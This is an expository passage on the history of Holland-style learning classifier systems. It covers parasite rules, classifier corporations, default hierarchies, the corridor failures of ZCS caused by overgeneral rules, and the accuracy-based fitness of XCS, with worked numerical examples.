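2. The light goes off. The system must press left if the light was red and right if it was green. A correct response earns 50 and a wrong one earns nothing.

On the second step, the detectors post the same message whichever light came on. The system can therefore beat chance only if it left itself a message on the first step. Let the detector messages be 0100 for red, 0101 for green and 0000 for no light. Four rules solve the task:

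- Red rule: if 0100, post 1000.
- Green rule: if 0101, post 1100.
- Left rule: if 0000 and 1000, press left.
- Right rule: if 0000 and 1100, press right.

The messages 1000 and 1100 get their meaning only from the rules that post them and respond to them. Message 1000 stands for "red" because the red rule posts it after a red light and the left rule responds by pressing left. If each rule bids a tenth of its strength, the strengths of all four rules settle at 500 and every response is correct.

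### An accurate message rule and a parasite

Now suppose that a mutation changes the last symbol in a copy of the red rule's condition from 0 to #. The new rule is

- Parasite: if 010#, post 1000.

The parasite rule posts the "red" message after either light. After a red light this adds nothing, because the red rule has already posted the message. After a green light it makes the left rule match when the right rule should act, and the two compete. In this example, a lottery weighted by their bids decides between them.

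The left rule wins about 41% of the green trials and earns nothing on them, so its strength falls to 354 and its bid to about 35. After a red light, the red rule and the parasite split that bid, getting almost 18 each. After a green light, the parasite gets the full 35 whenever the left rule wins, because no other rule posted the message that the left rule matched.

The parasite therefore receives about 16 per firing on average, slightly less than the red rule. But it is more general, specifying only three of its four positions. Under Holland's formula it bids 7.5% of its strength, while the red rule bids 10%, so the parasite settles at a higher strength.

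| | No parasite | Parasite present | Parasite present, red rule deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red rule | 500 | 177 | – |
| Parasite | – | 215 | 333 |
| Green rule | 500 | 293 | 293 |
| Left rule | 500 | 354 | 354 |
| Right rule | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Correct responses | 100% | 79% | 79% |

The parasite is now more likely than the red rule to become a parent and less likely to be deleted. If the system deletes the red rule, performance does not change, since the parasite still posts the message after every red light. The parasite's strength rises to 333 because it no longer shares payment with the red rule. The system would get every answer right if it had deleted the parasite instead, but the payments do not reveal this.

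The parasite loses strength on the green trials that the right rule wins, but it gains enough on the other trials to offset the losses that Holland expected to ruin it. Even a parasite that posts the "red" message only after a green light, and so never correctly, settles at a strength of about 146.

The problem also arises without the lottery. Suppose the highest bidder always wins, the left and right rules both start with a strength of 100, and red and green trials alternate, beginning with red. The left rule earns 50 on the first trial, outbids the right rule on the second, and keeps enough strength to outbid it on every later green trial. The right rule never fires, and half the responses are wrong.

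A tax does not fix the problem either. The parasite fires on every trial and the red rule on every other trial, so a tax charged at every step takes about twice as much from the red rule between payoffs as it does from the parasite.

The example also suggests why parasites might be hard to avoid when a system evolves its own messages. Posting a message benefits a rule only once another rule earns reward by reading it, and after that any rule that posts the same message can share the reward. Here the parasite is one mutation away from the accurate rule, so the genetic algorithm will keep producing parasites as long as the accurate rule reproduces. However, Smith's evidence comes from one memory problem, and he said only that parasites may be inevitable.

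### Classifier corporations

Smith thought the remedy was to group rules into larger structures, because the system could evaluate a parasite more accurately as part of one. Wilson and Goldberg had proposed such structures, which they called classifier corporations, in their 1989 review. The linked rules in a corporation stay together, and the system evaluates and breeds them as a unit.

Suppose that in the invented task the red rule forms a corporation with one copy of the left rule, and the parasite forms one with another copy. Each left rule responds only to its own partner. The first corporation acts only after a red light and receives 50 every time. The second also acts after a green light, when it receives nothing, so it averages 25 if it acts equally often after each colour.

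If each corporation bids a tenth of its strength, the first settles at 500 and the second at 250. The parasite had been the stronger of the two message rules, but it now belongs to the weaker corporation. The left rule's mistakes count against the rule that caused them, and the parasite can no longer collect from the left rule that the red rule supports.

Smith tried a corporation scheme in the same 1994 paper and reported this effect. He called the evaluation preliminary, so it supports the idea but doesn't show how well corporations would work on harder problems.

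In 1998, Tomlinson and Bull built a fuller version in *A corporate classifier system*. They started from ZCS, Wilson's simplified classifier system without a message list, and added an operator that links rules. The links affect breeding, and they also affect behaviour, because a corporation of linked rules can take control for several steps in a row.

This gives the system a kind of memory without messages. If two places in a maze look identical but require different moves, a single rule that responds only to its surroundings cannot distinguish between them. A corporation that began its sequence somewhere recognisable can make the right move, because its position in the sequence indicates where it is. This arrangement also removes the exchange that Smith's parasites exploited, since no rule has to give strength to another in return for a message.

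Tomlinson and Bull compared their corporate system with plain ZCS and with ZCSM, which adds memory, in several simulated mazes. These included Woods 1, where the surroundings are enough to choose a good move, and Woods 7, where they are not. Tomlinson and Bull judged the corporate system the most suitable of the three for the range of problems.

Tomlinson and Bull (2002), in *An accuracy based corporate classifier system*, then added similar links to XCS, Wilson's later system, which breeds rules according to how accurately they predict reward. They wanted to combine XCS's ability to find good general rules with the corporate system's ability to handle places that look alike, and they reported similar benefits.

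Grouping rules is difficult because a population of 400 rules contains 159,600 possible ordered pairs and about 64 million ordered triples, far too many to test. The system has to form groups by guesswork, and a long group takes more steps to test than a single rule. While a corporation is in control, it also blocks other rules that might suit the current situation better.

A group's score is a poor measure of its individual members, a weakness Grefenstette had identified in breeding whole lists of rules. Corporations can expose a parasite whose messages cause errors, but a useless rule that does not interfere may survive in a successful corporation, because the corporation earns as much as before and the useless rule breeds with the rest.

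## Default hierarchies and the failure of specificity bids

In the memory task, the parasite ended up stronger than the accurate red rule partly because it had one more wildcard. Removing every general rule that is sometimes wrong would be the simplest precaution, but Holland wanted to keep some of them.

Holland called such a rule a default. It specifies few positions and is often wrong when it wins, but it earns enough to survive. He thought a default was better than no rule, and that the system could improve it by adding an exception, a more specific rule that takes over where the default is wrong. A default and its exceptions form a default hierarchy.

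### How an exception protects a default

Suppose that every message starts with a 1, followed by readings from three sensors. The right answer is "yes" if any sensor reads 1 and "no" if all three read 0. Two rules are enough:

- Default: if 1###, answer yes.
- Exception: if 1000, answer no.

A system that allowed only rules that are never wrong would need four rules. It would keep the exception but replace the default with three narrower rules, with the conditions 11##, 1#1# and 1##1. With ten sensors, it would need eleven rules, while the default hierarchy would still need two.

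The saving is smaller in the multiplexer, a standard test for these systems. In the 11-bit version, three address bits pick out one of eight data bits, and the right answer is the value of that bit. A set without a default needs sixteen rules, one for each address and each value. Bacardit, Goldberg and Butz point out in *Improving the Performance of a Pittsburgh Learning Classifier System* that a default that always answers 0 needs only eight exceptions, making nine rules in all. Their system evolves whole ordered lists, so a rule's position determines its precedence, whereas in Holland's system the auction has to determine it.

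Holland argued that the auction would choose well between a default rule and its exceptions. An exception is more specific than its default, so it bids higher and usually wins. The default then pays nothing in a situation where it would have lost money. In the sensor example, suppose that all eight combinations of readings are equally common and a right answer earns 100. On its own, the default is wrong only when the sensors read 000, so it earns an average of 87.5 each time it fires. If the exception always wins in that case, the default's average rises to 100.

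An exception that is itself too broad becomes a default for still narrower exceptions. Holland expected these hierarchies to emerge automatically, because the genetic algorithm readily produces refinements of strong rules and, under the auction, a useful refinement benefits both itself and the rule it refines. As an example, he cited David Goldberg's doctoral thesis, which he had co-supervised.

### Goldberg's leak detector

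In *Computer-Aided Gas Pipeline Operation Using Genetic Algorithms and Rule Learning*, Goldberg (1983) trained a classifier system on an Apple II to run a simulated gas pipeline about 95 miles long. Each simulated hour, the system received coarse readings of pressure, flow, temperature, season and time of day, and chose one of four inflow rates. In some runs it also had to report whether the pipeline was leaking, which it had to infer from these readings because no instrument measured leaks directly.

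These runs started with sixty random rules, twenty of which reported on leaks. By the end of one run, two leak rules dominated:

- If anything at all, report no leak.
- If the inlet pressure is low, the outlet pressure is low and the pressure is falling very fast, report a leak.

This is a default hierarchy that nobody designed. The specific rule, which Goldberg judged the ideal leak detector for the simulated pipeline, was not in the starting population. A matching run without the genetic algorithm caught a high percentage of leaks, but it did so by raising more false alarms than random guessing would have.

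Goldberg repeated the experiment from a different random population, and this time the system did not find the ideal rule. It still outperformed random guessing and the version without the genetic algorithm. Goldberg blamed the small population. None of the rules in that run specified a very fast fall in pressure, and the genetic algorithm was unlikely to produce that combination by chance.

Default hierarchies therefore emerged automatically in one of two attempts, with some help from the way Goldberg set the rewards. He gave 12 points for detecting a leak, compared with at most 6 in normal operation, because leaks were relatively rare and he thought the leak rules would need the extra reward to survive.

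### Why specificity cancels out

Holland's argument requires the exception to keep outbidding the default. When two rules have equal strength, the more specific one bids more. But their strengths do not stay equal, and the difference eventually removes the exception's advantage.

Let r be a rule's specificity, c the bidding constant and R its average income each time it fires. The rule loses crs and gains R, so its strength stops changing when

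s = R / (cr)

Its bid at that point is

crs = R

Once strengths have settled, specificity cancels out of the bid, and each rule bids its average income. A general rule bids a smaller fraction of its strength, but it accumulates enough strength to make up for this.

Goldberg's thesis contains this derivation, with a small tax included. He used it to show that strengths remain stable and that a rule's bid works as a running average of its income. In the same chapter, he had multiplied strength by specificity so that the auction would favour rules that were high in both.

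The tax does not restore the exception's bidding advantage. With the constants Goldberg used for the pipeline, a rule that specifies four positions and fires at every step bids 97% of its income. A rule that specifies ten positions would bid 99% if it also fired at every step. But exceptions fire less often, and the tax still applies when they do not fire. If the ten-position rule fires on one step in ten, it bids only about 89% of its income. The default therefore outbids the exception when both earn the same amount per firing.

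Specificity does have a lasting effect on strength, which matters because strength also determines which rules breed. The figures in the next table are illustrative, not experimental. They assume that c is 0.1, that there is no tax or income sharing, and that the strengths have settled. They also assume that each rule's income stays at the value given and that the genetic algorithm chooses parents in proportion to strength, as Goldberg's did.

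| Rule | Specificity | Average income | Bid | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, always earns 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 1,250 |
| General, earns 100 half the time | 0.2 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| General, earns 100 a quarter of the time | 0.2 | 25 | 25 | 1,250 |

When both rules match the same input, the specific rule outbids the general rule that is right half the time, but the general rule is twice as likely to be selected as a parent. Even a general rule that is wrong three times out of four is selected as often as the specific rule, which is never wrong.

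Winning the auction therefore does not protect the specific rule for long, because the genetic algorithm is more likely to delete it than the general rule. Once the specific rule is deleted, nothing overrides the general rule when it is wrong.

The extreme case is a rule made entirely of wildcards. If specificity is the fraction of specified positions, this rule's specificity is zero and it never gives up any strength. It can win only when no other rule bids, but its strength rises without limit as it wins and earns rewards. Goldberg's "anything at all" rule did not have this problem because every rule in his system also specified a few tag positions, which marked a message as coming from the environment.

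### Exceptions that erode their own advantage

The auction has a further weakness even if the genetic algorithm never runs. In the sensor example, the default and the exception might both start with a strength of 100. With c at 0.1, the exception bids 10 and the default, which specifies one position in four, bids 2.5. In a lottery weighted by bids, the exception wins only 80% of the time when the sensors read 000.

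The more errors the exception prevents, the closer the default's average income comes to 100, which is also what the exception earns. Since each rule ends up bidding its average income, their bids move closer together. In the long run the default bids about 94 and the exception 100, so the default wins 48% of the time when the sensors read 000. The exception therefore prevents only about half of the default's errors, and the system answers correctly 94% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the default alone.

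Goldberg added random noise to the bids because he thought a strict auction would favour existing rules too heavily. If the highest bidder always won, the exception rule could keep winning as its margin over the default shrank, but with noise it will often lose once the margin is small.

Justin Smith attributes the instability of default hierarchies to the rules' risk neutrality. If the system discounted erratic income, a default rule that occasionally earns nothing would bid less. In the sensor example, this would help the exception rule win, but the discount would shrink as the exception prevented more of the default's errors.

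The problem is worse when the exception's situation is less valuable. Suppose the correct "no" earns 40 instead of 100. The exception's bid then settles at 40 at most, while the default averages 87.5 even if it answers wrongly every time the sensors read 000. If the highest bidder wins, the default takes over that situation permanently.

Goldberg's rewards had the opposite effect. Because a detected leak earned 12 points and normal operation at most 6, a leak rule that was usually right could settle at a higher bid than the default. Once strengths had settled, this difference in reward would have contributed more to the leak rule's advantage over the default than its specificity did.

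### Changing the auction and the payments

Rick Riolo tested default hierarchies in the second part of his 1987 study of the bucket brigade. Under the standard algorithm, correct exceptions did not always win against the defaults they were supposed to protect. His simple change to the algorithm brought the hierarchies as close to the best possible payoff rate as he wanted.

One way to get this effect is to use specificity again to decide which rule wins, without changing the amount deducted from the winner's strength. The following figures, which are not Riolo's results, apply this to the sensor example, with each right answer again worth 100.

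| Bid multiplied in the lottery by | Default wins when the sensors read 000 | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 94.0% |
| Specificity | 20% | 97.6% |
| Specificity squared | 6% | 99.3% |
| Specificity cubed | 2% | 99.8% |

The extra weight gives the exception a lasting advantage because it applies after the strengths have settled. But it also favours bad specific rules. With specificity cubed, a fully specific rule that earns an average of 2 would beat the default more than half the time, even where the default earns 100. The weight does not affect breeding, because the payments are unchanged and the default still settles at about four times the strength of its exception.

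Stewart Wilson's *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered* (1988) reported experiments indicating that a system should leave specificity out of the amounts it deducts from a rule's strength. In the earlier table, that change would give the accurate, specific rule a strength of 1,000 and the general rule that is right half the time a strength of 500. The specific rule would then be twice as likely to breed as the general one, instead of half as likely.

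Wilson's other findings contradicted Holland more directly. The bid competition did not improve performance or encourage default hierarchies. The hierarchies did form under a somewhat different algorithm, so Wilson objected to Holland's mechanism, not to the hierarchies themselves. He cautioned that his simplified classifier system might not behave like the standard one.

Taking specificity out of the payments removes the reproductive advantage of rules with more wildcards, but strength still depends on the size of the reward. A general rule that averages a reward of 50 would remain twice as strong as a perfectly accurate rule that earns only 25 in the situation it covers. If the two competed, the general rule would also bid higher.

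In *Reinforcement learning with classifier systems*, Robert Smith and Goldberg (1992) separated the two uses of the bid more completely. They gave each rule a priority factor, distinct from its strength, and changed the auction. An exception can then outrank its default without earning more or having a particular number of wildcards. In the case where the correct "no" earns only 40, the exception could have the higher priority while its strength still reflected its low earnings.

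Giving each rule a priority separate from its strength makes a stable hierarchy possible, but the system still has to learn which rule should take precedence. A poorly chosen priority can let a bad exception override a good default. If strength still determines which rules reproduce, an exception that applies in a low-reward situation can disappear from the population even when its priority is correct.

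### Useful defaults and harmful general rules

In Holland's original scheme, a useful default and a harmful general rule can look identical. Suppose two general rules, D and H, both have a specificity of 0.2. Each earns 100 in half of the situations it covers and nothing in the other half. With c at 0.1, both settle at a strength of 2,500 and bid 50. They cover different situations, and they differ most importantly in what the correct action would earn where each is wrong.

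| | Rule D | Rule H |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Bid | 50 | 50 |
| Reward for the correct action where the rule is wrong | 100 | 40 |
| Settled bid of a correct specific rule there | 100 | 40 |
| Highest bidder there | The correct rule | Rule H |

Rule D can serve as a default because a correct rule can outbid it where it fails. D's income will then rise, and the convergence described above will begin. Rule H blocks the correct rule, and the system loses 40 each time. A new specific rule might outbid H for a while if it starts with a high strength, but its bid will fall towards 40 as it pays for its wins. Tim Kovacs later called rules like H strong overgenerals.

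The program could separate D from H only by comparing each rule with its alternatives in particular situations. Neither a rule's strength, which is an average over everything the rule covers, nor its specificity provides this comparison.

Even D is useful only while its exceptions exist. If the system deletes them, D is wrong half the time again, even though its condition and action haven't changed. Similarly, Goldberg's "no leak" rule worked well alongside the rule that detected leaks, but on its own it would have missed every leak.

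Researchers eventually gave up on default hierarchies because of these difficulties. *XCS-DH* (2016), a paper on reintroducing them, attributes this to the difficulty of solving their credit assignment problems. XCS, which became the most popular classifier system, does not support them.

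## The collapse of a simplified system on long corridors, 1994–1995

By the early 1990s, it was hard to tell which part of a classifier system had caused it to fail. A useless rule might survive because of its messages, its small bids, the tax or the auction, all of which operated at once. In 1994, Stewart Wilson published ZCS, the "zeroth-level" classifier system, which removed most of these mechanisms and kept little besides Holland's competing rules. Cliff and Ross (1995), at the University of Sussex, reported in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS* that even this system broke down on the simple task of walking along a corridor. They traced much of the failure to overgeneral rules.

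### What Wilson removed

ZCS has no message list, so its rules respond only to the current input, and none can earn payments by posting messages, as Robert Smith's parasites had done. Bull and Hurst note in *ZCS Redux* that Wilson also dropped bids and any explicit use of specificity. A rule with more wildcards therefore no longer pays a smaller fraction of its strength.

Each step runs as follows, with the settings that Wilson used:

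1. The program finds the rules that match the input and groups them by the action they propose.
2. It adds up the strengths in each group and picks one action by a lottery weighted by the totals. The rules that proposed this action form the action set.
3. Every rule in the action set gives up a fifth of its strength.
4. The program multiplies the sum of these payments by 0.71 and divides the result equally among the rules of the previous action set.
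5. If the action brings a reward, the rules in the current action set share a fifth of it equally.
6. Rules that matched but proposed a different action lose a tenth of their strength as a tax.

This is still a bucket brigade, since strength passes back from each action set to the one before. The factor of 0.71, called the discount, is an addition to Holland's scheme, in which all the rules in a settled chain have the same strength, so a long route to a reward looks as good as a short one. Bull recounts that Wilson had met this problem in 1985 with ANIMAT, a program that steered a simulated animal towards food. Wilson gave each rule an estimate of its distance from the food and divided the rule's strength by that estimate. The discount makes the estimate unnecessary, because every extra step reduces the value of the reward by 29%.

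Zang, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Tournament selection in zeroth-level classifier systems based on average reward reinforcement learning*, combine the payments into a single formula for the action set as a whole. With Wilson's settings it is

new S = S + 0.2 × (reward + 0.71 × S′ − S)

Here S is the total strength of one action set and S′ is the total strength of the next. The formula closely resembles Q-learning, which keeps a table of values, one for every action in every state, and moves each value towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Bull and Hurst consider ZCS closer to Sarsa, a related method that uses the action actually taken next. Cliff and Ross based the update on the strongest group of matching rules, whether or not the lottery had picked it, so their version was nearer to Q-learning.

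Both methods keep a separate value for each state. A ZCS rule with wildcards instead has a single strength for all the states it matches, so a reward in one of them can raise the apparent value of the same action in the others.

ZCS breeds an average of one new rule every four steps. It still chooses parents at random from the whole population, weighted by strength, but each parent gives half its strength to its offspring. ZCS also adds rules through a procedure called covering, which runs when no rule matches the input or when the matching rules have a total strength below half that of an average rule. The new rule matches the input and has some wildcards placed at random, a random action and average strength.

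### Failures in systems with memory

Cliff and Ross began by rebuilding ZCS and repeating Wilson's experiments. The program steers an "animat", a simulated animal, around a grid of blank cells, trees and food. Its input is sixteen bits, two for each of the eight neighbouring cells. On each step the animat tries to move to one of those cells, and running into a tree wastes the step. A trial begins in a random blank cell and ends at the food, which brings a reward of 1000. Each run had 10,000 trials and a population of 400 rules, and Cliff and Ross tracked the average number of steps per trial over the latest 50 trials. Their results closely matched Wilson's in both of his mazes, and as far as they knew, this was the first replication.

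They then added one or two bits of memory, which rules could read and change. In one maze, two cells look identical but need opposite moves. With one bit of memory, the system learned to tell the cells apart and found near-optimal routes. Without memory, it learned to choose each move about half the time, which is the best it could do there.

But the systems with memory sometimes learned a maze well and then suddenly dropped almost to the performance of their first trials. Cliff and Ross could not predict when this would happen, and it happened even when the memory was large enough for the maze.

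Cliff and Ross first suspected the memory, but luck was another possibility. Where several cells look alike, a move that is usually wrong may succeed several times in a row and gain strength, while the tax weakens the better move. To rule out luck, they designed a maze with a single winding path of 18 cells. Every cell looks different, and in each one only one of the eight moves leads closer to the food. They planned to run ZCS without memory as a control, which they expected to solve the maze easily, and then add memory to see what changed.

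### Corridors of 6 to 18 cells

Cliff and Ross were surprised to find that ZCS could not learn the 18-cell corridor reliably even without memory. They then made shorter corridors, of every length from 6 to 14 cells, by filling the far end with trees. They left all of Wilson's settings unchanged and averaged ten runs at each length.

| Cells | Lowest possible average steps | Average steps with random moves | What happened |
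|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5 | 121 | Much as in Wilson's mazes |
| 9 | 5 | 253 | Some temporary failures |
| 10 | 5.5 | 308 | A failure almost back to the level of the early trials |
| 13 | 7 | 504 | Failures in different runs began to merge into long bad periods |
| 14 | 7.5 | 580 | The average was very rarely near the optimum |
| 18 | 9.5 | 937 | No reliable strategy |

The corridor's layout determines the averages for random moves. Except at the far end, one of the eight possible moves leads forward, one leads back and six hit trees. Cliff and Ross estimated their random baseline by simulation.

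In corridors of more than 11 cells, performance at the worst point on the averaged curve was worse than random walking. The worst points for the shortest corridors look better than they should, because much of the learning there happened in the first 50 trials, before the program could calculate its first average.

Averaging also hides how abruptly the failures began. In one run on the 13-cell corridor, ZCS found rules that gave near-optimal performance, but from around trial 8520 it did worse than random walking for about 500 trials. This is possible because an animat with bad rules can repeat the same wrong move many times, whereas one that moves at random never gets stuck for long.

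### How rules near the food crowd out the rest

Wilson and Goldberg had warned in 1989 that long chains of rules were fragile. ZCS is simple enough that one can trace in detail how the early rules in a chain disappear. Cliff and Ross called this process "greedy classifier creation", and it results from two inequalities.

One difference between the cells is how much experience the animat gets in them. It has to pass through the cell next to the food wherever it starts, but it needs to act in the furthest cell only when it starts there. In a corridor of 14 cells, the nearest cell therefore gets 14 times as many visits as the furthest, even if the animat never makes a mistake.

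The rules also differ in how much reward they receive. Those for the cell nearest the food receive the full reward, those for the next cell 71% of it, and those for the third cell 71% of that. After 13 such reductions, the rules for the fourteenth cell receive about 1.2% of the full reward.

Because the program chooses parents by strength, most new rules descend from rules used near the food. The population stays at 400, so each new rule replaces an old one, most often a weak one used further from the food. Cliff and Ross counted the rules that matched each cell four times during a run on the 14-cell corridor, and found that disproportionately many matched the cells near the food.

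Rules that act together split their reward, so the 400 rules should be divided among the cells roughly in proportion to the reward available in each. The rough calculation below, which is not in their paper, shows how few rules this would leave for the furthest cell if each rule served only one cell.

| Cells | Pay at the furthest cell, if the nearest gets 1000 | Rules for the furthest cell |
|---|---|---|
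| 6 | 180 | 24 |
| 9 | 65 | 8 |
| 12 | 23 | 3 |
| 14 | 12 | 1 |
| 18 | 3 | Fewer than 1 |

With only one or two rules for a cell, a few unlucky deletions can remove them all. Covering then has to supply a replacement, and its random action is wrong seven times out of eight. A wrong rule also weakens slowly. If it sends the animat into a tree, it gives up a fifth of its strength, but the animat stays in the same cell, so the same rule fires again and most of that strength returns to it. According to the strength-update formula, the rule loses only about 6% of its strength per step, so it takes about 12 steps to lose half, at which point covering can try again.

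This explains a single very long trial, but Cliff and Ross saw that it did not readily explain 500 in a row. A trial ends only when the animat reaches the food. By then, the program must have found the correct move for every cell on the way, so the next trial should go well. Cliff and Ross considered a chain reaction, in which repairing one distant cell deletes the weak rules for another, but concluded that overgeneral rules played a much larger part.

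### The same rule at cell 2 and cell 7

If the cells are numbered outwards from the food, the correct move is south at cell 2 and north at cell 7. The surroundings of the two cells differ only to the north and north-east. A rule with the action "move south" and wildcards in the four positions that describe those two neighbours therefore matches in both cells. It moves the animat towards the food from cell 2, but back towards the far end from cell 7.

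Crowding near the food makes such rules common. The rules for cell 2 breed often, and crossover and mutation give some of their offspring extra wildcards. Some of these offspring also match distant cells, where few other rules compete with them.

If every cell had its own rules, those proposing the correct move would have a total strength of 710 at cell 2 and 128 at cell 7 once payments had settled. If rules that also matched cell 7 held a fifth of the strength at cell 2, the wrong move would be more likely than the correct one at cell 7. At cell 13, where the correct move has a total strength of only 16, between 2% and 3% of the strength at cell 2 would be enough.

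These rules also block the repair procedure. Covering starts only when the matching rules are weak, and an overgeneral rule already has strength from other cells. A rule with ten times the strength at which covering begins would have to send the animat into a tree about 39 times before the program created an alternative. The rule can also regain strength at the end of the trial. In the 14-cell corridor, the animat has to pass through cell 2 from 13 of the 14 possible starting cells, and each time the rule fires there it receives a share of the reward for a correct move. By the next trial it may again be strong enough to send the animat the wrong way at cell 7.

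Cliff and Ross found rules of this kind in the failing system. At trial 8543, during the long period of poor performance in the 13-cell corridor, the rules matching the cells beyond cell 7 recommended moves away from the food or into trees. These rules were much stronger than covering would have made them, and they were general enough to match cells nearer the food. Similar rules often matched the distant cells even when the system as a whole was performing almost optimally.

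### Moving trained rules to a longer corridor

Cliff and Ross also tested whether rules learned near the food could interfere farther away. They trained ZCS for 5000 trials on a four-cell corridor, then placed the resulting rules in the 18-cell corridor. The system had never encountered cells 5 to 18, so it should have had no preference there.

The system strongly favored wrong moves in eight of those fourteen cells (5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 13, 15 and 16). The rules responsible also matched at least one of the first four cells. Over several such tests, rules that matched cell 2 affected five distant cells. Generalization helped once, at cell 18, where a rule learned near the food happened to give the correct move.

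This is good evidence that overgeneral rules can spread wrong moves to distant cells the animat has never visited. It does not show how much overgeneral rules contributed to the collapses, because the rules for the distant cells had no chance to develop before the transfer.

Cliff and Ross changed only the length of the corridor, and failures became more severe as the path grew. But a longer path leaves fewer rules per cell, increases the total discount and adds distant cells where a rule from near the food can be wrong, so the comparison cannot separate these effects. The conclusion that crowding and overgeneral rules together cause the collapses, and that overgeneral rules are chiefly responsible for prolonging them, rests on inspecting runs step by step. Cliff and Ross did not run the corridors without wildcards, which would have removed overgeneral rules while leaving the uneven reward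 in place.

They also did not test a remedy for crowding that Wilson had suggested when he introduced ZCS. He had foreseen the problem and proposed doing some of the breeding within groups of rules that match the same input, so that rules for distant cells would not have to compete with rules for cells near the food to be selected as parents.

The collapses occurred even without memory, which had originally been suspected as the cause. Adding one or two bits of memory did, however, make performance in the corridors significantly worse.

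### An open plane instead of a grid

Every corridor was a grid, so the failures might have come from the animat's artificial movement from cell to cell. Cliff and Ross therefore built a world in which position varied continuously, a square plane 52 units on each side with one round obstacle and a small reward zone nearby. The animat had eight simple light sensors that could detect the obstacle but not the reward. Each movement was half a unit long and deviated at random by up to 22.5 degrees from the chosen direction.

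The program kept the animat moving in the chosen direction until its sensor readings changed or it reached the reward, and only then updated the rules' strengths and chose again. Learning after every tiny movement would have made the chains extremely long.

Random choices gave an average journey of about 790 units, and no strategy could average less than about 20. Over ten runs, ZCS did better than random but showed little sign of steady improvement. Individual runs again had periods of good performance that ended in sudden collapse.

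The animat's movements suggested that this happened because the system was lengthening its own chains. Near the reward, some rules sent the animat back and forth between two neighbouring zones with different sensor readings. It often reached the reward this way, but each crossing counted as another step. Cliff and Ross concluded that the grid was not the cause. Unlike in the corridor experiments, they did not show general rules competing with specific ones, so this experiment is stronger evidence for the difficulty with long chains than for their account of overgeneral rules.

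### Changing the discount and the settings

If discounting starves the rules at the far end, then a different way of valuing delayed rewards should help. Zang and colleagues removed the discount and instead subtracted the average reward per step from every payment:

new S = S + 0.2 × (reward − average reward + S′ − S)

With perfect play in the 14-cell corridor, the average reward is about 133 per step. Each extra step from the food lowers an action's value by that same amount, whereas under discounting the differences between neighbouring cells shrink to almost nothing at the far end. Zang and colleagues report optimal or near-optimal performance on large problems that require long chains, and their mazes included the 18-cell corridor. They also replaced the lottery for choosing parents, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the use of average reward alone.

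Bull and Hurst kept the discount at 0.71 in the same corridor but doubled the population to 800 and raised the fraction of strength that rules give up from a fifth to four-fifths. ZCS then averaged around 20 steps, and it reached the optimum when they stopped breeding new rules and always chose the strongest action. They blamed the original settings, which they thought had disrupted the sharing of rewards, and did not accept that overgeneral rules were the underlying fault.

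Cliff and Ross attributed the weakness to what ZCS rewards. The system does not penalize a rule that is right at cell 2 and wrong at cell 7, as long as the rule collects enough reward overall. They suggested basing fitness on accuracy instead, which Wilson was already trying in his next system, XCS.

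## Fitness from accuracy: Wilson's XCS

Wilson introduced XCS in 1995, in *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy*. Earlier systems used a rule's strength both to predict payoff and to select parents. XCS separates these roles. Each rule keeps a prediction of the payoff its action will bring, which the system uses to choose actions. The genetic algorithm selects parents by how accurate their predictions have been, not by how large they are. A rule that always earns 200 is therefore more likely to be chosen as a parent than one that earns 1000 half the time and nothing otherwise.

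Bull considers this the most significant difference between XCS and all the classifier systems before it, although parts of the idea were older.

### Earlier attempts to reward consistency

Holland and Reitman's CS-1 sharply cut the fitness of a rule that predicted too much reward, but Holland dropped this penalty when he adopted the bucket brigade. Booker later reintroduced something similar. In the 1989 version of his system, as Bull describes it, each rule carried an estimate of how much its rewards varied. When too many rules matching an input had inconsistent rewards, the program raised the fitness of the consistent ones and ran the genetic algorithm. Booker also chose both parents from rules that matched the same input, so that the program would not mix rules for unrelated situations.

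Frey and Slate (1991), in *Letter Recognition Using Holland-Style Adaptive Classifiers*, turned to accuracy after having trouble with strength. They trained classifier systems to recognise distorted capital letters from 20 fonts, using 16,000 images, and tested them on another 4,000. Sixteen numbers described each image, including its width and the position of its dark pixels. The systems received feedback after every letter, so they did not need a bucket brigade.

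With some settings, the strength-based systems performed steadily for a while and then collapsed. Frey and Slate describe a default hierarchy that lost one or two critical exception rules. The general rules that these exceptions had protected then began to make many errors, and the system soon discarded many rules that had been successful. Frey and Slate blamed badly balanced rewards, taxes and bids, and looked for a scheme with fewer settings to balance.

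They replaced strength with two measures:

- Accuracy is the number of times a rule was right when it matched, divided by the number of times it matched plus two. The rule with the highest accuracy decides the answer.
- Utility is the number of times a rule decided the answer correctly, divided by the number of letters presented since its creation. The program deletes rules whose utility is too low.

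The extra two in the first measure keeps new rules from scoring too high through luck. A rule that has been right ten times out of ten scores 0.83, while one that has been right 90 times out of 100 scores 0.88. Frey and Slate also lowered a rule's accuracy if it did worse when it decided the answer than when it merely matched. They could not explain why some rules did this.

The new accuracy-based system recognised 81.6% of the test letters, compared with 80.8% for the best strength-based system that created rules in the same way. The difference is 32 letters out of 4,000, which could be due to chance. The accuracy-based system was easier to tune and used 1,040 rules rather than 1,302. A strength-based system that also bred rules did slightly better than both, at 82.7%. In the run that scored 81.6%, the program built new rules from letters it had misidentified, so the result is little evidence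 of how well accuracy works as a basis for breeding.

Frey and Slate's scheme also differs from XCS in that it keeps an inaccurate default rule as long as no better rule takes over its cases. Specialists override the default because they are more accurate. XCS breeds rules according to their accuracy, so a rule that is only usually right has little chance of reproducing.

### One cycle of XCS

XCS had to work with delayed rewards, which Frey and Slate's measures could not handle. It therefore measures how accurately a rule predicts payoff, including discounted future payoff, instead of counting right answers. One cycle runs as follows, according to Bull's description of the system in its later form:

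1. The program collects the rules that match the input into the match set. If there are none, covering creates one.
2. For each action in the match set, the program averages the predictions of the rules that propose it, giving more weight to rules with higher fitness.
3. The program chooses an action, usually at random on half the trials, so that it keeps learning about every action. On the other trials it takes the action with the highest average prediction.
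4. The rules that proposed the chosen action form the action set, and the program carries out the action.
5. The program updates the error and prediction of every rule in the action set.
6. It converts each rule's error into an accuracy, divides that by the total accuracy of the action set, and moves the rule's fitness towards the result.
7. If enough time has passed, on average, since the rules in the action set last took part in breeding, the program selects two of them as parents according to their fitness. It then crosses and mutates them.
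8. When the population is full, the program deletes rules from the population as a whole, favouring those that tend to appear in large action sets.

If p is a rule's prediction, e its error, R the payoff and β the learning rate, often 0.2, the updates in step 5 are

new e = e + β(|R − p| − e)
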